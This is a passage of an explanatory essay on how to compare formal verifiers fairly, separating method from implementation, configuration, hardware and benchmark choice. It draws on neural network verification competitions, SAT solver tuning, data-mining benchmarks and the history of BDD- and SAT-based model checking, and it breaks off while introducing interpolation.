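# How to compare formal verification methods fairly, and how much efficient implementation matters

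## What is compared when verifiers are compared

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system, such as a circuit, a program or a neural network, has a stated property. Unlike testing, which checks only some inputs, a proof covers every input. Such proofs are usually too long and tedious for people to write, so engineers use a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove the property or find an input that violates it.

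Many verifiers do the same job. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen for neural networks alone in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. Developers of a new verifier normally argue for it by running it and its rivals on the same problems and counting how many each solves within a time limit. This count is easy to produce but harder to interpret, because a verifier can solve more problems thanks to a better idea, more efficient code, or more powerful hardware.

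### What a verifier takes in and returns

*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes one leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, as a function of four arguments: a neural network, a box of inputs (a range for each input), a set that the user hopes will contain every output the network produces on that box, and a time limit. Verifiers for circuits and programs take much the same kinds of arguments. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's yearly contest, defines an *instance* as one system with one property and one time limit, and a *benchmark* as a set of related instances.

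A run can end in four ways: the verifier reports that the property is proven, reports a violation with a counterexample (a concrete input that breaks the property), returns "unknown" because it stopped without an answer, or reaches the time limit. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, gives a very simple counterexample. The function is f(x) = x, the input can be anything within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The input 0.99 is allowed but produces an output of 0.99, so the property is false. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the system once, but a "proven" result usually comes with no check that takes so little computation.

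A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proven when the property is false, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. Usage varies slightly. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) counts a bogus counterexample as a failure of soundness, while the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts it as a failure of completeness. Soundness also concerns the network as the verifier models it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) constructs networks whose deployed behaviour differs from the full-precision model, and these mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

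Neither soundness nor completeness measures speed. A complete verifier may time out on every instance of a benchmark while an incomplete one settles most of them in seconds. Soundness still matters when comparing speed, because a program that answered "proven" to everything would be faster than any real verifier. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is a less extreme example. It samples inputs and reports a property as proven when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes those answers as high-confidence but unsound.

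### Three kinds of problem

Model checking asks whether a system that moves from state to state can reach a bad one. A state is a snapshot of every variable. At a road crossing, for example, it would include the lights and the timer that drives them, and the property to check might be that two crossing roads never have green together. In the simplest method, the verifier begins with the starting states, adds every state reachable in one step, and repeats until no new states appear. If it finds a bad state, the path to that state is the counterexample; otherwise, the property holds. A system with 100 true/false variables can have 2^100 states, more than 10^30, so practical model checkers need ways to handle huge groups of states without listing them.

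Many verifiers use SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula over true/false variables and decides whether some assignment makes it true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)" has a solution, with b and c both true. Adding "and not c" leaves it with no solution, because the first two parts force b to be true and the third then forces c to be true. To verify a circuit, an engineer writes a formula that is true exactly when the circuit misbehaves. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the circuit is proved correct. SAT was the first problem proved NP-hard (Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, 2016), and in practice no known method is fast on every formula. Solvers still handle many large industrial formulas, and other tools build on them. For example, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL inside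 α,β-CROWN.

Neural network verification checks whether every input in some region gives an allowed output. Cordeiro and colleagues express this with a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs. For every input x that satisfies P, the network's output f(x) must satisfy Q. A common property is robustness, which means that every input within a small distance ε of a given image yields nearly the same output as the image itself. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and getting closer. The benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each and 186 instances. According to Ladner and colleagues, verification originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances under a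 limit of 116 seconds per instance.

A region of inputs contains infinitely many points, so sampling can find violations but can never rule them out. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-complete for the common kind of network, which puts it in the same difficulty class as SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. SAT formulas can also be rewritten as neural networks, and one competition benchmark consists of 100 random formulas converted this way. Its designer knows the right answers in advance because he or she knows which formulas have solutions.

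### Branch and bound on a small example

Most leading neural network verifiers use *branch and bound*. They compute a guaranteed range for the output, and if that range is too loose to show whether the property holds, they split the problem into pieces and try again on each.

A network small enough to work through by hand shows why splitting helps. It uses ReLU units, where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The input x lies in [-1, 1], the output is y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), and the property to verify is that y is at most 1.5. The form of bound propagation that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a range through the network one operation at a time.

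| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(-x) | Bounds on y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [-1, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | nothing proven |
| [-1, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | proven |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 1] | proven |

On the whole range the upper bound is 2, which is above 1.5, so it doesn't prove the property. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic allows both terms to equal 1 at once, when one of them is always zero and y is the absolute value of x. Splitting the range at x = 0 gives an upper bound of 1 on each half. The two halves together cover every input, so these bounds prove the property.

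Had the property been that y is at most 0.9, the same procedure would have found a violation. Repeated halving towards the right-hand end reaches the piece [0.9375, 1], where the lower bound on y is already 0.9375 and every point is a counterexample. (Trying x = 1 at the outset would have been quicker, and real verifiers usually do run such a search first.)

Boetius and colleagues reduce the procedure to a loop that leaves three choices open: which piece to take next, how to compute its bounds, and how to split it. Taking pieces in order of arrival, bounding them with intervals and halving the input range already gives a complete verifier, but it is impractical for images, which have thousands of inputs to split. Verifiers for larger networks therefore tend to split on the ReLUs, treating negative and positive inputs to a unit as separate cases. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves that one such scheme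 is sound and complete. Once every undecided ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is a linear function and the verifier can solve that case exactly. N undecided ReLUs can produce 2^N cases, and *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that listing them all is infeasible. The hope is that good bounds settle most branches near the top of the tree.

Results from the 2026 competition show roughly how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately simple baseline that searches for a counterexample and computes bounds without splitting. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Both tools compute their bounds with the same library, so most of the gap is probably due to splitting, although they ran on different machines.

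The loop's running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time spent on each. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) observes that the number of subproblems alone often approximates the total bounding time well. This holds while the time per subproblem stays about the same, but not when one verifier computes tighter bounds that take longer to compute than another's, or handles many subproblems in parallel.

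### Five sources of one running time

Suppose verifier A finishes in 10 seconds and verifier B in 100. At least five things could cause the difference, and any reported win raises the question of which of them is responsible.

One is the *method*, the idea or algorithm. In the small example, it determines how many subproblems are needed, however well the verifier is programmed. Splitting at 0 settles the property with three subproblems, counting the original. Splitting first at 0.8 would leave the piece [-1, 0.8] with an upper bound of 1.8, and would need five subproblems. Linear bounds, which track how each unit depends on the inputs, need no split.

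The *implementation* is the particular program that carries out the method, including its language, data structures and low-level code. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) comes close to isolating its effect. Luna is a C++ version of α-CROWN, a method for computing bounds that previously had practical implementations only in Python. On benchmarks from the 2025 competition, Luna ran faster overall than the leading Python version and had less start-up overhead. Its bounds were also "comparable or tighter", which makes it a little harder to separate method from implementation. The published algorithm leaves many choices open, and two programmers who make them differently get different answers as well as different speeds. Bugs are also part of the implementation. Agate, a new entrant in 2026, proved 254 properties but finished with a score of zero. Its author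 attributes part of the poor result to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, so the score is not evidence against Agate's method.

The result of a comparison also depends on *configuration*, the settings a user can change without touching the code. In *Boosting Verification by Automatic Tuning of Decision Procedures*, Hutter, Babić and colleagues (2007) used a program to search for good settings for a SAT solver called Spear. They report that, compared with extensive tuning by hand, these settings made Spear 4.5 times faster on average on one family of verification problems and 500 times faster on another. Hoos gives the times behind the larger figure in *Meta-algorithmic techniques in SAT solving*. MiniSAT, a well-known rival solver, averaged 161.3 seconds. Spear averaged 787.1 seconds with its designer's settings, 35.9 seconds with automatically chosen general-purpose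 settings, and 1.5 seconds with settings chosen for that kind of problem. So Spear was almost five times slower than MiniSAT or about a hundred times faster, depending on how its 26 parameters were set. The comparison includes no tuned version of MiniSAT, so the last figure favours Spear. Tuning can also speed up neural network verifiers. König, van Rijn and Hoos tuned the optimisation software inside two of them, MIPVerify and Venus, and cut processor time by average factors of up to 4.7 and 10.3 respectively.

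*Hardware* is the most obvious source of unfairness and perhaps the hardest to remove, because different methods suit different machines. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at the same time on a graphics processor (GPU). A method in which each step has to wait for the previous one would gain little from the same chip. Comparing the two on a GPU therefore favours α,β-CROWN, but using an ordinary processor takes away the advantage it was designed to have.

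The last source is the *choice of instances*. Two of the 2026 entrants, CORA and NNV, ran on the same type of rented machine. On a benchmark of safety certificates for controllers, CORA solved 11 of 12 instances and NNV solved 5. On a benchmark of networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment, NNV solved all 62 and CORA solved 45. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on the benchmark. The time limit is part of the instance, so changing it can also change the ranking.

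Holding some of the five fixed does not separate the effects of the others. For example, the university group that wrote NNV in MATLAB rewrote it in Python as a successor called n2v. In 2026 both tools ran on the same type of machine and the same 186 ACAS Xu instances, and NNV solved 177 while n2v solved 118. Hardware and instances cannot explain that gap. The newer code may be slower, or it may lack some of the older tool's analyses. n2v's settings may also be less mature, since the team tailors NNV's approach to each benchmark. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations. Separating the causes is even harder when a method exists only as a slow prototype, and researchers disagree about what such a prototype can show.

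## Whether a slow prototype can show that a method is better

Most new verification methods begin as a *prototype*, a rough program written to try out an idea. Prototypes usually run slower than tools that other groups have improved for years. A prototype's author often argues that the idea is still better and that only the code is slow. Researchers who study algorithms by experiment have disagreed since at least the 1990s about whether to accept this argument. Much of their evidence comes from optimisation, route planning and data mining, where the same question arises.

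Both sides accept that running time measures a method only indirectly, through its implementation. Mendling, Leopold and colleagues (2023) note in *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* that programmers' choices can change the time by orders of magnitude, even on identical hardware and system software. The two sides disagree about whether researchers should respond by relying less on running times or by writing better code.

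### The case against races

In *Testing Heuristics* (1995), the operations researcher Hooker compares most experiments on algorithms to track meets. A researcher thinks of a new algorithm, races it against known ones and publishes if it wins. Hooker considers differences between machines the least serious source of unfairness, because everyone can use identical machines. Differences in coding skill, tuning and effort are much harder to remove. A new algorithm may have to compete with commercial code that contains decades of work, including clever use of memory caches and assembly language.

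Hooker's example is linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The older *simplex* method moves from corner to corner of the region the constraints allow, while *interior-point* methods move through the inside. Hooker reports a suggestion by Lustig, Marsten and Shanno that interior-point methods were lucky in their timing. Had they appeared a couple of years later, after simplex programs such as CPLEX had rapidly improved, researchers might have judged them too unpromising to pursue. This is speculation, so it is weak evidence that speed comparisons lead researchers to abandon good methods. But it is plausible, since the same prototype would have been compared with much better simplex programs.

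Hooker argues that even a fair comparison would show which program is faster but not why. Each program contains every clever device its author could think of, so the programs differ in many ways at once. He also objects that writing polished code takes time a researcher could have spent on more experiments. (It takes less time now than in 1995, thanks to ready-made libraries and, more recently, AI systems that write code.) He imagines structural engineers who learn only by building entire bridges in competition with each other. They would complete a few experiments a year and struggle to learn anything general from them.

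Hooker prefers controlled experiments, and he illustrates them with SAT solvers that work by branching. Such a solver picks a variable, tries it as true and then as false, simplifies the formula after each choice, and continues until it finds a solution or runs out of cases. A *branching rule* decides which variable to pick and which value to try first. Some rules work much better than others, and Hooker and his co-author Vinay wanted to know why. They tested two hypotheses:

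- Good rules choose the branch that is most likely to have a solution.
- Good rules choose the branch that simplifies the formula most.

Two mathematical models of the first hypothesis predicted that certain rules would beat others, but experiments clearly contradicted these predictions. A model of the second hypothesis made predictions that agreed with experiment.

The study used plain solvers, without the usual techniques for speeding them up, to isolate the effect of the branching rule. This made its best times slower than some already published. It would have failed as an entry in a speed contest, but it ruled out a natural explanation of why good rules work. Its support for the second hypothesis is weaker, because a different explanation could lead to the same predictions.

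Both hypotheses concern the size of the search tree, so Hooker would count its nodes and leave running time out of it. One of his formulas, with the variables renamed, shows why the count doesn't depend on the quality of the code:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

Setting a to either true or false leaves "b" and "not b", which contradict each other. The tree therefore has three nodes, the original formula and its two branches. Any program that follows this procedure visits three nodes, however fast it runs. To predict running time, Hooker would estimate the work at each node separately and combine that estimate with the node count.

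On this view, a prototype only has to generate the right tree. Hooker compares the prototype to an astronomer's simulation of a galaxy, which doesn't have to run at the same speed as the galaxy.

### How much the code alone can change

The best measurements of how much implementation affects running time come from data mining. *My Journey to Data Mining* (Kriegel, 2017) summarises a study of several standard algorithms by Kriegel, Schubert and Zimek. They found that implementations of the same algorithm could differ in running time by two orders of magnitude or more. In scikit-learn, a popular Python library, they measured a 500-fold slowdown when they replaced a single function, the compiled one for Euclidean distance, with an interpreted Python version that computes the same distances. Data-mining programs call the distance function so often that it can dominate the total running time.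 Python would probably slow a verifier much less if the verifier used a compiled library for its heavy arithmetic.

The developers of ELKI, a data-mining framework in Java, also timed successive versions of their software on one machine, using 110,250 images, each represented by eight numbers. The tasks included DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense regions, and single-link clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. The developers also ran DBSCAN with an index, which finds nearby points without checking every point.

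| Task | Version 0.2 | Version 0.4 | Version 0.6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN without index | 2,368 s | 669 s | 443 s |
| DBSCAN with index | 303 s | 111 s | 34 s |
| Single-link clustering | 5,099 s | 1,354 s | 613 s |

Every task in ELKI became five to nine times faster. ELKI's developers attribute the large gains in version 0.4 to removing places where Java automatically converts plain numbers into objects and back. This did not change the algorithm's steps.

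The table also gives some evidence that a slow prototype can show that a method is better. An index is a data structure, but it changes which distances the program computes, so here it acts like a change of method. The oldest version in the table took 303 seconds with an index, while the newest took 443 seconds without one, so the better method was faster even with much slower code. Someone who tested the index only in version 0.2 would have correctly concluded that it helps but underestimated how much, since it made DBSCAN about 8 times faster in that version and 13 times faster in version 0.6.5.

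Comparisons between frameworks are less reassuring. On the same data, ELKI 0.6.0 ran DBSCAN in 478 seconds and LOF, an algorithm for finding outliers, in 545. WEKA, another Java framework, needed 5,090 seconds for DBSCAN and 2,612 for LOF. DBSCAN was therefore faster than LOF in ELKI but took almost twice as long in WEKA. The two algorithms do different jobs, so nobody would choose between them on speed, but a ranking of two rival methods could flip in the same way. WEKA's DBSCAN later became eight times faster when its developers removed unnecessary safety checks. The largest gap ELKI's developers report is 280-fold, between their own LOF and one written for the R language. They have an interest in ELKI looking fast, but the differences between versions of their own software also show how much implementation affects running time.

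If code alone can produce a 280-fold gap, a tenfold gap between two separately written programs is very weak evidence about their methods. This undermines claims that a slow prototype's method would be fast if implemented well, and equally claims that a polished program won because of a new idea. Kriegel recommends implementing all the methods in one framework and comparing how their running times grow with the size of the data, rather than single running times.

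### The case for reasonably efficient code

Johnson (2001), in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*, agrees that experiments usually give direct information only about implementations. He still makes "use reasonably efficient implementations" one of his ten principles, which he calls surprisingly controversial. His experience comes largely from the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The best programs for it owe much of their speed to sophisticated data structures and other tricks. Researchers with a new idea often leave these tricks out and compare their program with a rival whose tricks they have switched off, assuming that the result would be the same if both programs had them.

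Johnson calls this argument "highly suspect" for three reasons. Nobody knows how much a trick would speed up a new method until someone implements the trick. The trick may also help one method more than the other. And researchers can't run as many tests or handle instances as large with slow programs, so the most informative comparisons may be missing.

A hypothetical example shows how the second problem can reverse a result. Suppose a plain verifier has to solve 100,000 subproblems, each of which takes one unit of time. A new rule eliminates 80,000 of them but triples the time for each that remains, so the total falls to 60,000 units, a 40% reduction. Now suppose a stronger verifier already has another technique that eliminates 90,000 of the original subproblems, including 75,000 that the new rule would also eliminate. Without the rule, this verifier takes 10,000 units. With it, 5,000 subproblems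 remain at three units each, so the total rises to 15,000 units, a 50% increase.

The number of subproblems falls fivefold in the plain verifier but only twofold in the stronger one, so counting them in the plain verifier alone would overstate the improvement. The error comes from leaving out the other technique. A prototype that included it would have shown the twofold reduction, however slowly it ran. "Inefficient implementation" covers two different defects. Some prototypes perform the same steps as a finished tool but take longer over each, which leaves the counts unchanged. Others omit steps, which can change the counts completely. Hooker's solvers omitted steps, so his findings about branching rules may not carry over to solvers with more techniques. Testing that would require adding the techniques one at a time.

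Johnson warns against tuning code to save the last 10% of running time. He suggests that the code in an experiment should be about as good as code people would use in the real world, to within a constant factor. He allows an exception when the main measurement is something that implementation tricks would not affect, such as the quality of a solution, and admits to having used that excuse himself. In verification, the exception would cover the bounds that a method computes and often the number of subproblems. So Johnson and Hooker disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

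### From subproblems to seconds

For branch and bound, the rough product given earlier connects the two kinds of measurement:

total time = number of subproblems × average time per subproblem

Take method A, which has a mature implementation, and method B, which exists only as a prototype.

| Program | Subproblems | Time per subproblem | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 10 microseconds | 10 s |
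| B, prototype | 20,000 | 2 milliseconds | 40 s |
| B, with code 4 times faster | 20,000 | 0.5 milliseconds | 10 s |
| B, with code 50 times faster | 20,000 | 40 microseconds | 0.8 s |

A runs 4 times faster than B, but B does better on the count by a factor of 50. Neither figure determines which would be faster if both were implemented equally well. B would be faster only if its code could be sped up more than four times as much as A's. If A's code became three times faster, B's would have to become twelve times faster to match it.

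Many prototypes could realistically be made four times faster. ELKI's DBSCAN sped up by more than that between versions 0.2 and 0.6.5, even though version 0.2 was already published software. A fifty-fold speedup is possible if the prototype spends its time in an interpreted inner loop, like the Python distance function, but it would be rash to assume one. The possible speedup depends largely on what the program does during those 2 milliseconds. If a well-optimised library takes 1.5 of them to solve a linear program for each subproblem, better code around the library could save at most 0.5 milliseconds, and B would still need at least 30 seconds. An afternoon of *profiling*, which means measuring how much time a program spends in each of its parts, would be enough to find this out.

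Johnson has seen studies that compare pruning methods only by the number of subproblems each one generates. He points out that the method with fewer subproblems may spend so much longer on each one that the whole search takes longer. Reporting only B's 50-fold advantage in subproblems would hide the fact that each one takes 200 times as long.

Hooker grants that a small search tree may require more simplification at each node, so he proposes counting something finer, such as the number of terms and clauses that the solver deletes. Multiplying that count by the average time per deletion would then predict the running time. This helps, but the prediction can still be wrong, because identical operations can take very different times. A modern processor adds two numbers in less than a nanosecond, while fetching a number from main memory takes on the order of 100 nanoseconds. A billion simple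 steps might therefore take about a second if the data fits in the fast cache beside the processor, and more than a minute and a half if every step has to wait for main memory.

Hooker's rule is to measure what the theory predicts "and nothing more". Johnson wants researchers to report overall running time even when a count is their main subject, so that readers can see whether the count tracks the time. He seems to be right, since recording the time takes almost no effort and a reader who cares only about the theory can ignore it. Johnson suspects that authors often leave out running time because their code is slow enough to cast doubt on the results.

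### When growth outweighs code

Better code usually divides the running time by a roughly constant factor. A method whose work grows more slowly with the size of the instance gains an advantage that keeps increasing, so it eventually overcomes any constant factor. Suppose that n measures the size of an instance, for example by the number of undecided ReLUs in a neural network. Method A needs 2^n subproblems and method B needs 2^(n/2), but each of B's takes 1,000 times as long. B is faster when

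1,000 × 2^(n/2) < 2^n

Dividing both sides by 2^(n/2) gives 2^(n/2) > 1,000, which holds when n is at least 20. If A takes 10 microseconds per subproblem and B takes 10 milliseconds, the times are as follows.

| n | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 s | 0.3 s |
| 20 | 10.5 s | 10.2 s |
| 30 | 3 hours | 5.5 minutes |
| 40 | 127 days | 2.9 hours |

If B's code were ten times slower, its crossover point would rise only from n = 20 to n = 27. But a comparison with a time limit could easily miss B's advantage. With a limit of 100 seconds, A solves instances up to n = 23, while the slower version of B stops at n = 19, so A would win on every such benchmark. The subproblem counts show B's advantage even within the range that its prototype can reach. Between n = 10 and n = 18, A's count increases 256-fold and B's only 16-fold.

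Real instances rarely follow such formulas, because a verifier settles many branches early, and the number varies by instance. Researchers have to estimate the growth from measurements, and measurements on small instances can be misleading. Johnson gives an example from his own work on bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. He concluded from experiments on lists of 200 items that a simple strategy called Best Fit was on average 5.6% worse than optimal for a standard kind of random list. Later experiments with 100,000 items or more implied that the gap disappears as the lists grow, and a mathematician has since proved this. Researchers using a slow prototype are especially prone to this error, since it may be able to run only small instances.

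A proof of an algorithm's growth rate avoids the problem of extrapolation, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm becomes faster than the alternative at a useful size. With a billion items, an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as n^(4/3) can finish in 20 minutes, while one that grows as n² would need more than a year. But many algorithms published for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, have only slightly better growth rates. On networks of reasonable size, their extra overhead more than cancelled the gain. Kriegel therefore asks authors to demonstrate the size at which the better growth rate begins to matter.

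### Which claims slow code can support

A claim that a method is "better" can mean several things, and slow code is good evidence for some of them.

| Claim about the new method | What a slow prototype has to show | What could still undermine the claim's practical value |
|---|---|---|
| It needs fewer subproblems | Lower counts on the same instances, with the rival's main techniques included | Each subproblem takes too long |
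| It computes tighter bounds | Tighter bounds for the same network and inputs | The bounds take too long, or prove no further properties |
| Its work grows more slowly | A proof, or counts over a wide range of sizes | The crossover lies beyond any useful size |
| It handles a new class of problems | Correct answers where existing tools have none | An easy extension of an old tool does the same |
| It is faster in practice | A lower running time despite the slow code | The rival was poorly configured, or the instances were unrepresentative |

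Tightness of bounds is perhaps the easiest of these to establish. If one method proves that an output is at most 1 and another proves only that it is at most 2, the first bound is tighter on any computer, apart from rounding. But some methods improve a bound step by step, so a comparison between them has to fix the number of steps or show the bound after each one. Otherwise the faster program may produce tighter bounds just because it completed more steps before the time limit.

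Speed matters least when no earlier tool could solve the problem. The first ACAS Xu verifications were far too slow for a modern competition, but that didn't weaken the claim that a computer could prove properties of such networks. An author who says that existing tools fail does need to check this carefully, because a tool that times out with its default settings may succeed with better ones.

A prototype that runs slower than its rival does not show that its method is better in practice, however small its search tree. It can still support a conditional claim. In the example of A and B, a paper could report that B needs 50 times fewer subproblems but takes four times as long overall, and would overtake A if its code became more than four times faster relative to A's. If the paper also included a profile of where the time goes, readers could judge how likely that speedup is, and a better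 programmer could try to achieve it.

Slow code is also poor evidence *against* a method. Johnson recalls several early papers on simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end. The papers reported that other approaches were always better on the problems studied, but their experiments used settings that severely limited how long the search could run. In later experiments, simulated annealing ran for a very long time and performed very well on the same kinds of problem, even against other algorithms that also ran for a long time.

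## How model checking became faster

Since the 1980s, researchers have replaced the leading method of model checking several times, and programmers have kept improving the code behind each one. The field is a useful test of the arguments about prototypes because, on several occasions, someone improved the code for an established method or wrote a second implementation of a new one. The results give a fair idea of how much of the gain came from the method.

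A small circuit, a three-bit counter, is enough to explain how the methods differ. It starts at 0, counts up to 5 and returns to 0. It never shows 6 or 7, but its wiring means that 6 would lead to 7, and 7 would lead to 0. The property to verify is that the counter never reaches 7.

### Storing states one at a time

The oldest model checkers separately store every state they reach. For a counter that cycles from 0 to 5, such a program stores the six states, finds that 5 leads back to 0, and stops. On larger systems it runs out of memory. Around 1990, these programs could handle at most about 100 million states.

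SPIN, Gerard Holzmann's checker for communication protocols and other concurrent programs, can check larger systems by using *partial-order reduction*, which avoids exploring the same steps in every possible order. Suppose five processes each take ten steps that don't affect the other processes. Each process can be at any of 11 points, so there are 11^5 = 161,051 combined states, but any single order of the 50 steps passes through only 51 of them. If the property doesn't depend on the order, SPIN can explore just one. Real processes do affect each other, so the saving is usually much smaller, but it still comes from the method rather than its implementation.

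With *bitstate hashing*, SPIN uses each state's contents to compute a few positions in a huge array of bits, and sets those bits to 1 instead of storing the state. If each state takes up 100 bytes, a gigabyte of memory can store 10 million of them. The same gigabyte contains 8 billion bits, so even if SPIN sets three bits per state and leaves nine-tenths of them at 0, there is room for more than 250 million states.

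However, a new state may map to bits that are already 1. SPIN then treats it as already visited and skips it, along with everything reachable only through it. In an array that is one-tenth full, this happens to about one new state in a thousand. Any violation SPIN finds is still real, but the search is no longer sound, so its speed isn't comparable with that of an exhaustive run.

### Whole sets of states in one diagram

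A *binary decision diagram*, or BDD, represents a set of states as a flow chart of yes/no tests on variables. The counter's reachable states, 0 to 5, are the three-bit numbers whose top two bits aren't both 1. The diagram for this set first tests the top bit. If that bit is 0, the state is in the set. If it is 1, the diagram tests the middle bit, and the state is in the set only if that bit is 0. The diagram never tests the last bit, so it needs only two tests to describe all six states.

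A diagram can be much smaller than the set it represents. The set of all 100-bit numbers with an even number of 1s has about 6 × 10^29 members, but its diagram needs only 199 tests. A model checker can compute the successors of every state in such a set with one series of operations on the diagram. It can also easily check whether it has found any new states, because each set has exactly one diagram for a given order of the variables.

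By about 1990, researchers had used binary decision diagrams (BDDs) to verify models with more than 10^20 states. Better code for the older method, which stored states individually, couldn't have achieved this, because 10^20 states would fill 12.5 million terabytes even at one bit each. But the advance was less general than these state counts imply. The running time of a BDD-based checker depends on the size of its diagrams, and some systems with far fewer states have diagrams too large to build.

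The order in which the diagram tests the variables also greatly affects its size. For example, a diagram might represent the condition that, among 20 pairs of variables, both members of at least one pair are true. It needs 40 tests if the members of each pair are next to each other in the order, but about two million if all the first members come before all the second members. Configuration or a heuristic inside the program determines the order, and a bad order can easily cancel out the benefit of excellent code.

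### Rival packages on the same recordings

Most model checkers leave operations on diagrams to a separate library, called a BDD package. In 1998, Yang, Bryant and six colleagues, several of whom had written rival packages, ran an unusually well-controlled comparison of them. They recorded the BDD operations that a model checker performed while it verified a collection of models, then replayed the recordings in each package. Because every package carried out the same operations, differences in the model checker's own algorithm could not affect the result.

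The developers used the measurements to make their packages substantially faster. They also found that model checking places very different demands on a package than the standard test at the time, which was building diagrams for the outputs of circuits without memory.

*CacBDD* (Lv, Su and Xu, 2013) describes two of the reasons, caching and garbage collection. A package combines two diagrams by splitting the task on a variable and treating each half in the same way, so the same small tasks recur. The package caches recent results, but if it has discarded one it needs again, it must repeat that task and possibly all the smaller tasks it splits into. Garbage collection removes parts of diagrams that the program no longer uses. In model checking, many of these parts soon become useful again, so a package that removes them early has to rebuild them.

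Yang and colleagues left open how a package should resize its cache while it runs. Fifteen years later, Lv and colleagues proposed a rule and tested it on the 1998 recordings. CUDD, perhaps the most widely used package, enlarges its cache when a large share of lookups succeed. CacBDD, the package Lv and colleagues developed, doubles its cache when that share has risen since the last enlargement. To isolate the effect of the rule, they also built a version of CacBDD that used CUDD's rule but was otherwise identical.

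| Workload | CUDD | CacBDD with CUDD's cache rule | CacBDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 circuits without memory | 687 s | 543 s | 496 s |
| 16 model-checking recordings | 4,110 s | 4,474 s | 1,993 s |
| of which "furnace17" | 430 s | 1,274 s | 10 s |
| of which "mmgt20" | 345 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| of which "futurebus" | 255 s | 1,504 s | 547 s |

The last two columns show the effect of the cache rule. It more than halved the total time for the model-checking recordings and made furnace17 run 124 times faster, although two of the 16 recordings account for about 90% of the time saved. On the circuits it saved only 9%, so a developer who tested the rule on circuits alone would have had little reason to keep it.

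The cache rule explains only part of the difference between the packages. On mmgt20, CacBDD was about 24 times faster than CUDD with either rule, so something else in the code must cause that gap. On futurebus, CUDD was twice as fast as the finished CacBDD, and it was also faster on three other recordings. As with neural network verifiers, the ranking depends on the workload and may change with the next release.

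Conclusions about BDDs as a method have lasted better. The circuits include multipliers of 10 to 16 bits, which BDDs are known to handle poorly because the diagrams grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the variables. Each extra bit more than tripled the running time in both packages. At 16 bits, CacBDD was 1.35 times faster than CUDD, about the same difference in running time as a quarter of a bit would make.

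BDD packages still had room to improve. Janssen's *A consumer report on BDD packages* (2003) compared 13 of them and found that quality varied widely and even the better ones lacked some of the latest techniques. *Binary decision diagrams on modern hardware* (Pastva, 2023) found that much of the running time was spent waiting for main memory, whose delay has hardly improved for at least a decade. Arranging the data so that the processor waited less often made the operations at least as fast as spreading them over eight processor cores.

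### From diagrams to SAT solvers

In 1999, Armin Biere and colleagues introduced *bounded model checking*, which uses a SAT solver in place of diagrams. The checker picks a number of steps k and writes a formula with a separate copy of the state variables for each moment:

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and ... and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and bad(sₖ)

A solution to the formula is an execution that reaches a bad state after k steps. If there is none, the checker increases k. This is a good way to find bugs, and it doesn't require choosing a variable order for a diagram. Proving a property is harder. For the counter, the formula has no solution for any k, and checking every k up to 5 proves this because every reachable value appears within five steps. For a large circuit, the number of steps needed is usually unknown or far too large to check.

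Early experiments favoured SAT, but not always by much. On 17 of Intel's internal benchmarks, a SAT-based checker with default settings took about as long as a BDD-based checker that experts had tuned. The two programs also simplified the circuits differently before starting, so the near-tie is weak evidence about how the methods compare. SAT did seem to save experts the time they would have spent on tuning.

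Cabodi, Camurati and Quer disputed the emerging view that SAT-based checking was more robust and scaled better than BDD-based checking. They extended BDDs to larger circuits by first exploring an approximation of the reachable states, and argued that BDDs could then compete on bounded model checking. Their improvement was a new method, not just better code for the old one. Even so, the strongest hardware checkers now rely mainly on SAT solvers. BDDs remain standard in some other areas, such as verifying probabilistic systems.

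In 2003, Ken McMillan found a way to turn bounded checks into complete proofs. When a formula has no solution, a SAT solver can produce a proof of that fact. From this proof, the checker extracts an *interpolant*, a condition that holds for every successor of the current states but for no state that can reach a bad one within the bound. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2024) give the whole loop, and the counter shows how it behaves:

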